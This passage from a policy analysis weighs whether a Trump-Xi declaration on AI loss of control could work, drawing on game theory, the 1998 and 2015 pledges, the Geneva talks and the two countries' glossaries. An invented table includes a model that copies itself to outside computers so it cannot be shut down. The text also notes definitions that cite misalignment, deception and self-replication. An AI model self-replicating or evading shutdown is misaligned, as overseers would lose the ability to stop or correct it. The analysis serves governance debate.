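A law would cover every company in its territory, so each would know that its domestic rivals faced the same limits. That would largely remove the problem with the four rivals, though companies would still worry about foreign ones. A law would also be slow. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but its audits start a year later, and several generations of models could appear in between.

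Before the September talks, Reuters reported that the Trump administration had floated a lighter approach, which was to ask American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress thinks this is inadequate after the break-ins. Self-policing would also leave each company unsure whether its competitors were doing the same.

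In China, a leader's words may influence companies with fewer formal steps. Some experts took Xi's July 2026 call for human control of AI as a sign that Beijing might restrict the models Chinese companies give away. Companies that expect new rules may change their plans before the rules are written. But Xi can send that signal alone. A joint declaration with Trump would add to it mainly by showing Chinese officials that the subject matters to relations with Washington.

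### Ways a declaration could do harm

A declaration could leave people feeling safer than they are. In the first table, a state that restrains itself while its rival races gets 0, the worst result. Suppose the true chance of Chinese restraint is 50 per cent, but the ceremony persuades Washington that it is 70. Washington then restrains itself and gets an average of 2, when racing would have given it 2.5.

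The Manchester experiment provides some evidence for this worry. In Aumann's kind of game, messages increased the share of rounds in which only one player took the risk from 27 to 47 per cent. Going by the frequencies that Clark and colleagues report, players earned slightly less with messages, about 638 points a round compared with 649 without.

Governments are less trusting than students, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to stop a major project because of one sentence. The United States would keep watching Chinese data centres by satellite whatever Xi had signed. The public and legislators are easier to reassure, and some might conclude that the two presidents had the problem under control. The Center for American Progress tries to guard against this by asking that the same statement commit both countries to further talks, which would at least give journalists a date on which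 to ask about progress.

The other danger is that a declaration would strengthen the belief that there is a race and so help to start one. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could do the same. A commission that advises Congress on China has already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. If the two presidents announced that nobody could win the race, Chinese officials who had not thought their country was in one might wonder whether they were falling behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, states are more inclined to race when they are confident that someone can build superintelligence, and a warning from two presidents could add to that confidence.

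Diplomats could avoid the word "race" and say only that neither country benefits from AI that humans cannot control, but they would then lose the claim about winning, which is the part that contradicts Trump's slogan. Two presidents also probably could not add much to the already widespread belief that a race is under way. Alibaba has published its roadmap to superintelligence, American companies openly say they are trying to build AGI, and the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*.

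## Whether each side would believe the other

Washington and Beijing would judge a joint declaration on AI partly by how earlier promises between their leaders turned out. In 1998 Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin promised not to aim nuclear weapons at each other's countries, and in 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Nobody could check the 1998 promise, though American companies could partly check the 2015 one. Within about three years of the 2015 promise, Washington was accusing China of breaking it.

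### The 1998 promise on nuclear targets

During Clinton's visit to Beijing in June 1998, the two presidents announced that neither country would target "strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control" at the other, according to the White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998). Waller's *No nukes pointed this way?* (1998), a hostile newspaper column, reports that Clinton modelled the idea on a 1994 accord with Boris Yeltsin and that Beijing had already turned down at least two similar requests. Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda* quotes Clinton as saying the agreement "would completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch.

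That was too strong, because a crew that has removed the target coordinates from a missile's computer can load them again within minutes. Satellite photographs of a silo cannot show where the missile inside would go. The promise could have made an accidental launch less harmful, because the United States had set its missiles to fall in the ocean unless someone gave them a target. It made less difference on the Chinese side. Outside experts believed that China stored its twenty or so missiles able to reach the United States without fuel or warheads, so a crew would have needed hours to prepare one anyway.

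Neither government has publicly withdrawn the promise, and outsiders cannot tell whether either keeps it. The promise also did not make Beijing more willing to believe an American explanation in a crisis. In May 1999 American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Many people in China still think the bombing was deliberate. An American official reporting an escaped AI model would face the same suspicion.

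### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On September 25, 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a competitive advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. It would not have prohibited another theft like the one the United States had discovered earlier that year, in which hackers whom American officials linked to China took the records of more than 21 million people from the government's personnel office.

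Companies can sometimes detect a break-in, so there was some evidence of what happened next. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. The number of active intrusions it saw fell from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016.

The promise cannot explain most of that fall, because FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi met. There are several other explanations:

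- In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies.
- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which made it riskier for military hackers to sell their services on the side.
- The remaining hackers may have chosen fewer targets and hidden better, in which case FireEye's count exaggerates the fall.
- In the weeks before Xi's visit, the Obama administration let it be known that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking.

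Xi probably made the promise partly to avoid sanctions, so the promise is hard to separate from the threat of sanctions. The promise may also have helped keep the numbers low after 2015.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Within a month, another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempts to break into seven American technology and drug companies, the first of them the day after the announcement. By late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. That December, prosecutors charged two men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies in a campaign linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusation. The two countries had begun a trade war earlier that year, so Beijing may have decided that it no longer had good relations to protect. The public evidence also fits a more sceptical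 account, in which the hackers had only used the quiet years to regroup.

The 2015 promise also shows how a pledge's wording can leave room for argument. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output, a practice known as distillation. Lim and Kok report that the agencies thought this probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". China called the charge groundless. Even if the charge is true, Beijing could say that it kept its promise, because a government can be aware of copying without knowingly supporting it.

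### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The Geneva talks produced no pledge, and people on both sides cite them as evidence of bad faith. Officials from the White House and State Department led the American delegation, and the head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese one.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes the most detailed complaint. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he blames Beijing for sending diplomats, who complained about chip controls, to meet American technical experts. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, concludes more mildly that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI".

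Both accounts are American. News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*, a repost of a New York Times article, adds that the Americans wanted to discuss misuse of AI by China, so their agenda went beyond dangers the two countries share. The chip controls were the American AI policy that mattered most to Chinese officials, who had reason to raise them at the first official meeting on AI.

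Officials had described the Geneva meeting as the first of several. Neither government has explained why there was no second, but the two sides had not agreed on what the talks were for, and an American election was six months away. Early in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model. According to News Times, Scott Singer thinks Americans were relaxed about including China in safety talks while they felt sure of their lead, and that DeepSeek ended that confidence.

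*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the Chinese AI safety newsletter aisafetychina, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons later that year. The meeting may have helped, but the negotiation lasted more than a year, so it must have begun before the delegations met in Geneva.

### The American case for distrust

McGuire attributes the trouble in Geneva to how Beijing sees arms control in general. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have written that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Xi has cited the Soviet collapse as a warning to the party. Campaigners who offer him Gorbachev as an example may therefore make their proposal less attractive.

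McGuire also thinks Chinese leaders lack the experience that made American and Soviet leaders take arms control seriously. Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing in arms control before the Cuban missile crisis, but nine months after it, in 1963, they signed their first hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. McGuire somewhat understates China's experience. In 1969, after border clashes with the Soviet Union, China's leaders left Beijing for fear of a nuclear attack. But they responded by digging shelters and building more weapons, not by negotiating limits, which supports McGuire's broader point.

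McGuire says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments but lists no cases. Missile exports are a likely example. *U.S. Seeks Pact With China on Targeting Missiles* (Erlanger, 1998) reported that two weeks before the 1998 summit, the United States was still pressing China to put in writing its promises to restrict missile technology for Pakistan. At the summit, China promised only to "actively study joining" the main international group that controls such exports, according to Diamond. China applied in 2004 but is still not a member, partly because the United States doubted its export controls.

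The argument is most persuasive on incentives, which do not depend on anyone's character. McGuire put China about eight months behind the United States in May 2026 and thinks Beijing believes it can close the gap. A limit would hurt a country in that position more than it would hurt the leader, because it would keep that country behind. The country would also want any talks to cover the chips it needs to catch up. McGuire sees the Lima sentence as a special case and doubts that the two countries would give up AI in any other military field. If Bessent described it correctly, the Shenzhen understanding on "major" military operations is a partial but vague counterexample.

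McGuire considers three policies. The United States could loosen its export controls and hope that China behaves well once it catches up. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Chinese leaders' minds. Or it could apply "maximum pressure", which McGuire recommends. Under this policy, the United States would extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24 by closing the gaps that let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips. It could still hold talks, but only on safety, not export controls. McGuire expects that if China were far behind and frightened of American AI, it would accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States, and would keep to them for fear that superior American systems would detect any cheating.

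The weak point is that a two-year lead would give American leaders less reason than ever to accept limits, and Beijing would know it. Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that the offer would never come and put all their effort into catching up. McGuire could answer that the United States would at least be safer from Chinese AI in the meantime. That is a good reason for pressure if China is the main danger, but a weaker one if the main danger is an American system that nobody controls.

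### The Chinese case for distrust

McGuire's policy is also the best evidence for Chinese sceptics, who think Americans talk about safety to slow China down. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, who supports continued talks, told the New York Times that many Chinese scholars, especially in security and defence, see the talks as a trap. They point to Trump's loosening of AI rules at home. In their view, Jiang said, "the US is talking about one thing but doing the other" (News Times).

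Chinese skeptics can also cite statements from American AI companies. On May 14, 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic published an article arguing that tighter chip controls and other measures could secure a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, published in a Chinese state newspaper, Tang and Hu (2026) dismissed the article as an attempt to hold back competitors. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown to improve safety, and said in the same essay that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world", as Lim and Kok report. Amodei may sincerely believe both, but a reader in Beijing would notice that the company calling for a slowdown also wants China to stay behind the United States.

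On August 30, 2026, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, demanded that American companies follow the rules first. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account often signals official thinking. Its post, titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease", alleged that Anthropic's Claude covertly monitored users. It described American proposals for control as an attempt to make China "accept an order partly defined by American companies". Bloomberg also reported that Chinese officials were growing anxious that someone might use Anthropic's Mythos model against their country.

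Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in aisafetychina, wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

China's suspicions have a factual basis, since American officials openly say they want to keep China behind. The suspicion that American concern about safety is insincere is less convincing, because many of the Americans who worry most about losing control of AI also want to restrain American companies, and Washington has restricted some American models while leaving downloadable Chinese ones alone. China's demand that the US regulate its own firms first is reasonable, but it also gives Beijing a reason to keep delaying, because Beijing can always find an American rule that is too weak.

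Both sides cite the dispute over chip controls as a reason for distrust. McGuire treats Chinese complaints about the controls as proof that Beijing is not serious about safety, while Chinese sceptics treat the controls themselves as proof that Washington is not. Neither government will give way on chips to get a declaration, so each would sign while keeping the position on chips that makes the other doubt it.

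American talk of winning also weakens the people in China most likely to support a declaration. The researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan made things very hard for those in China arguing for safety rules, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

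### Whether China is racing at all

Rendall and colleagues quote Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, as saying that the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and that the country's top leaders have not made it a national goal. They argue that the real race is among American companies, which use China as an excuse.

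The AI Plus policy does not mention superintelligence, and an article in Transformer gives further evidence against a Chinese state project to build AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has not gathered China's computing power in one place, as such a project would probably require. The Chinese company Zhipu, which says it wants AGI, had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The article is not independent confirmation, because it draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, but anyone can check the plans.

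In the Tsinghua University report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. According to Lu, China treats general AI as infrastructure to spread through the economy, while the United States treats it as a finish line. Lu's claim about the documents is too simple, because the five-year plan uses the Chinese phrase that usually translates "AGI", although the phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Politburo had already called for attention to it in April 2023.

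Many American officials and scholars believe that China is racing in secret. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva and later joined Anthropic, told the Senate in December 2025 that the party was "mobilizing vast national resources to try to catch up and surpass us". Chhabra (2025) cited a speech from that April in which Xi told the Politburo to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and key technologies. The speech is good evidence that Xi wants China to lead in AI, but it does not show that he wants superintelligence. China could try to overtake the United States in robots, chips and factory software without trying to build superintelligence.

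McGuire's own figures count against a large secret project. McGuire expected China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms. Smuggled and rented chips would add to that, but a crash programme would have to take much of the supply from companies that badly need it, and people would notice. A slower route is easier to hide because it needs no government decision. Alibaba and DeepSeek could stay a few months behind the American companies and reach superintelligence soon after them.

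If China is not racing, Xi could sign a statement against an uncontrolled race and give up almost nothing. Washington would learn little from his signature, because he would also sign if China were racing in secret. American sceptics would call the exchange a bad bargain because only the United States would be restraining a real programme.

Xi's signature would be better evidence that China isn't racing if he also took a step that a racing government would be reluctant to take. For example, Beijing could tell Alibaba to withdraw its public roadmap to superintelligence, or make Chinese companies disclose their largest training runs. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument also gives Washington a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on trusting Xi. If China is not racing, the United States can slow down somewhat without losing, and American intelligence agencies can keep checking whether China has started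 to race by tracking where the chips go.

### What each side means by "loss of control"

Even if the two governments believed each other, they might be agreeing to different things. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, and their teams have written parallel glossaries to learn what each side means by its terms. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the New York Times that the teams had reached no consensus on "loss of control" (News Times).

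American experts define loss of control as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", for reasons that include misalignment, deception and self-replication (a later addition to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024)). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese literature has no established definition. It proposes that control is lost when either the system does not operate according to the objectives humans intended or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The Chinese entry also lists "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists learn from an AI system how to make them.

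The definitions agree about the case that worries campaigners most and differ on several more ordinary ones. The cases in this table are invented.

| Case | Chinese experts' entry | American experts' entry |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to outside computers and nobody can shut it down | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| A warehouse system misreads its goal and wrecks the stock before an operator switches it off | Loss of control, because it did not do what people intended | Probably not, because the operator could still stop it |
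| A chatbot that works normally teaches a terrorist to make a nerve agent | Loss of control over weapons knowledge | Misuse, not loss of control |
| A Chinese chatbot answers questions that the censors forbid | Arguably loss of control, because it defeats its makers' intentions | Not loss of control |

The Tsinghua entry also suggests borrowing two tests from international law that courts have used to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Effective control" requires the state to have directly ordered the particular act. "Overall control" requires only that the state organise, coordinate or plan the group's operations, as well as pay or equip it. The stricter test would give odd results for AI, because a company that tells an AI agent to fix a program and lets it choose the steps has not ordered any of those steps. The agent would therefore be outside effective control even during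 routine work.

The wording about weapons comes from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards body published in September 2025. The framework also covers loss of human control over AI, and recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, think it was meant mainly for Chinese ministries and companies, because it came out during a domestic cybersecurity week and not at the United Nations a week later. That makes it better evidence of what Chinese experts think than a speech to foreigners would be. But it is not binding, loss of human control is one of nearly thirty risks it lists, and Sheehan and Singer judge that China still gives development more weight than safety.

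Xi's use of the phrase "loss of control" is ambiguous. In July 2026 he called for China and others to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", then spoke of preventing abuse and malicious use, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He could have meant AI systems escaping human control, terrorists misusing them, or both. American usage is not settled either, although Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that a California law and a Senate bill both refer to loss of control.

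The wider Chinese meaning of "loss of control" might make a declaration easier to sign, because it includes what the Trump administration worries about most. After the Beijing summit, Bessent said the planned talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (aisafetychina). The two presidents could sign a sentence on loss of control while both thinking mainly of terrorists, in which case campaigners would get the wording they wanted but not the commitment they meant it to express.

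### Whether self-interest is enough

Supporters of talks reply that neither government needs to trust the other if both fear the same disaster. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the incident channel "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust", only an admission that both are vulnerable. Some Chinese experts already use wording close to the campaigners'. In the Tsinghua report, Xiao Qian describes AI-assisted cyberattacks and small groups with biological weapons, and concludes, "Neither China nor the United States benefits from such a future" (Xiao and colleagues). In September 2026 Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*.

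Neither government needs to trust the other to take precautions it would want whatever its rival did. Beijing would want to stop a Chinese model from escaping in any case, and it gains from an early warning about an American one. Trust matters more for slowing down, which depends on what each government expects of the other. The 2015 promise on hacking seems to have held best while Beijing wanted good relations, feared sanctions and knew that victims might catch it. Nobody has threatened a penalty for losing control of an AI system, so the only deterrent is the accident itself, which frightens leaders only if they think it could happen.

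The best evidence that a government believes an uncontrolled race cannot be won would be a sacrifice it makes at home to keep AI under control, without asking for anything in return. Chinese regulators could block a popular model because it failed a shutdown test. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its framework into binding standards faster than the United States would, so such a test could appear fairly soon. The US administration could publish its secret licensing rules and show that it had delayed a model over concerns about control, not just hacking.

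Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's. This shows that Chinese researchers take the danger seriously enough to measure it, but not that officials would stop a model because of the results.

The incident channel could provide stronger evidence if one government used it to report an embarrassing failure before journalists found out. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, says that "a huge way to influence China is just to honestly show what we're observing" (quoted by the Center for American Progress). A government that hid an escape, or answered a warning by asking for chips, would confirm the sceptics' expectations. Whether Beijing sends engineers to the AI dialogue this time would also be evidence.

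A declaration could be useful even if neither government believed the other, because officials and scientists in each country could act on it as soon as their own president had made it, even if they distrusted the other president. In the spring of 2026, Bessent publicly criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for including Chinese researchers in a Washington discussion of AI risk, and Chinese scholars who favour talks also face suspicion. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told the New York Times that the two leaders need not sign a binding pact, only "send a signal" that Americans and Chinese can continue to cooperate on AI (News Times).
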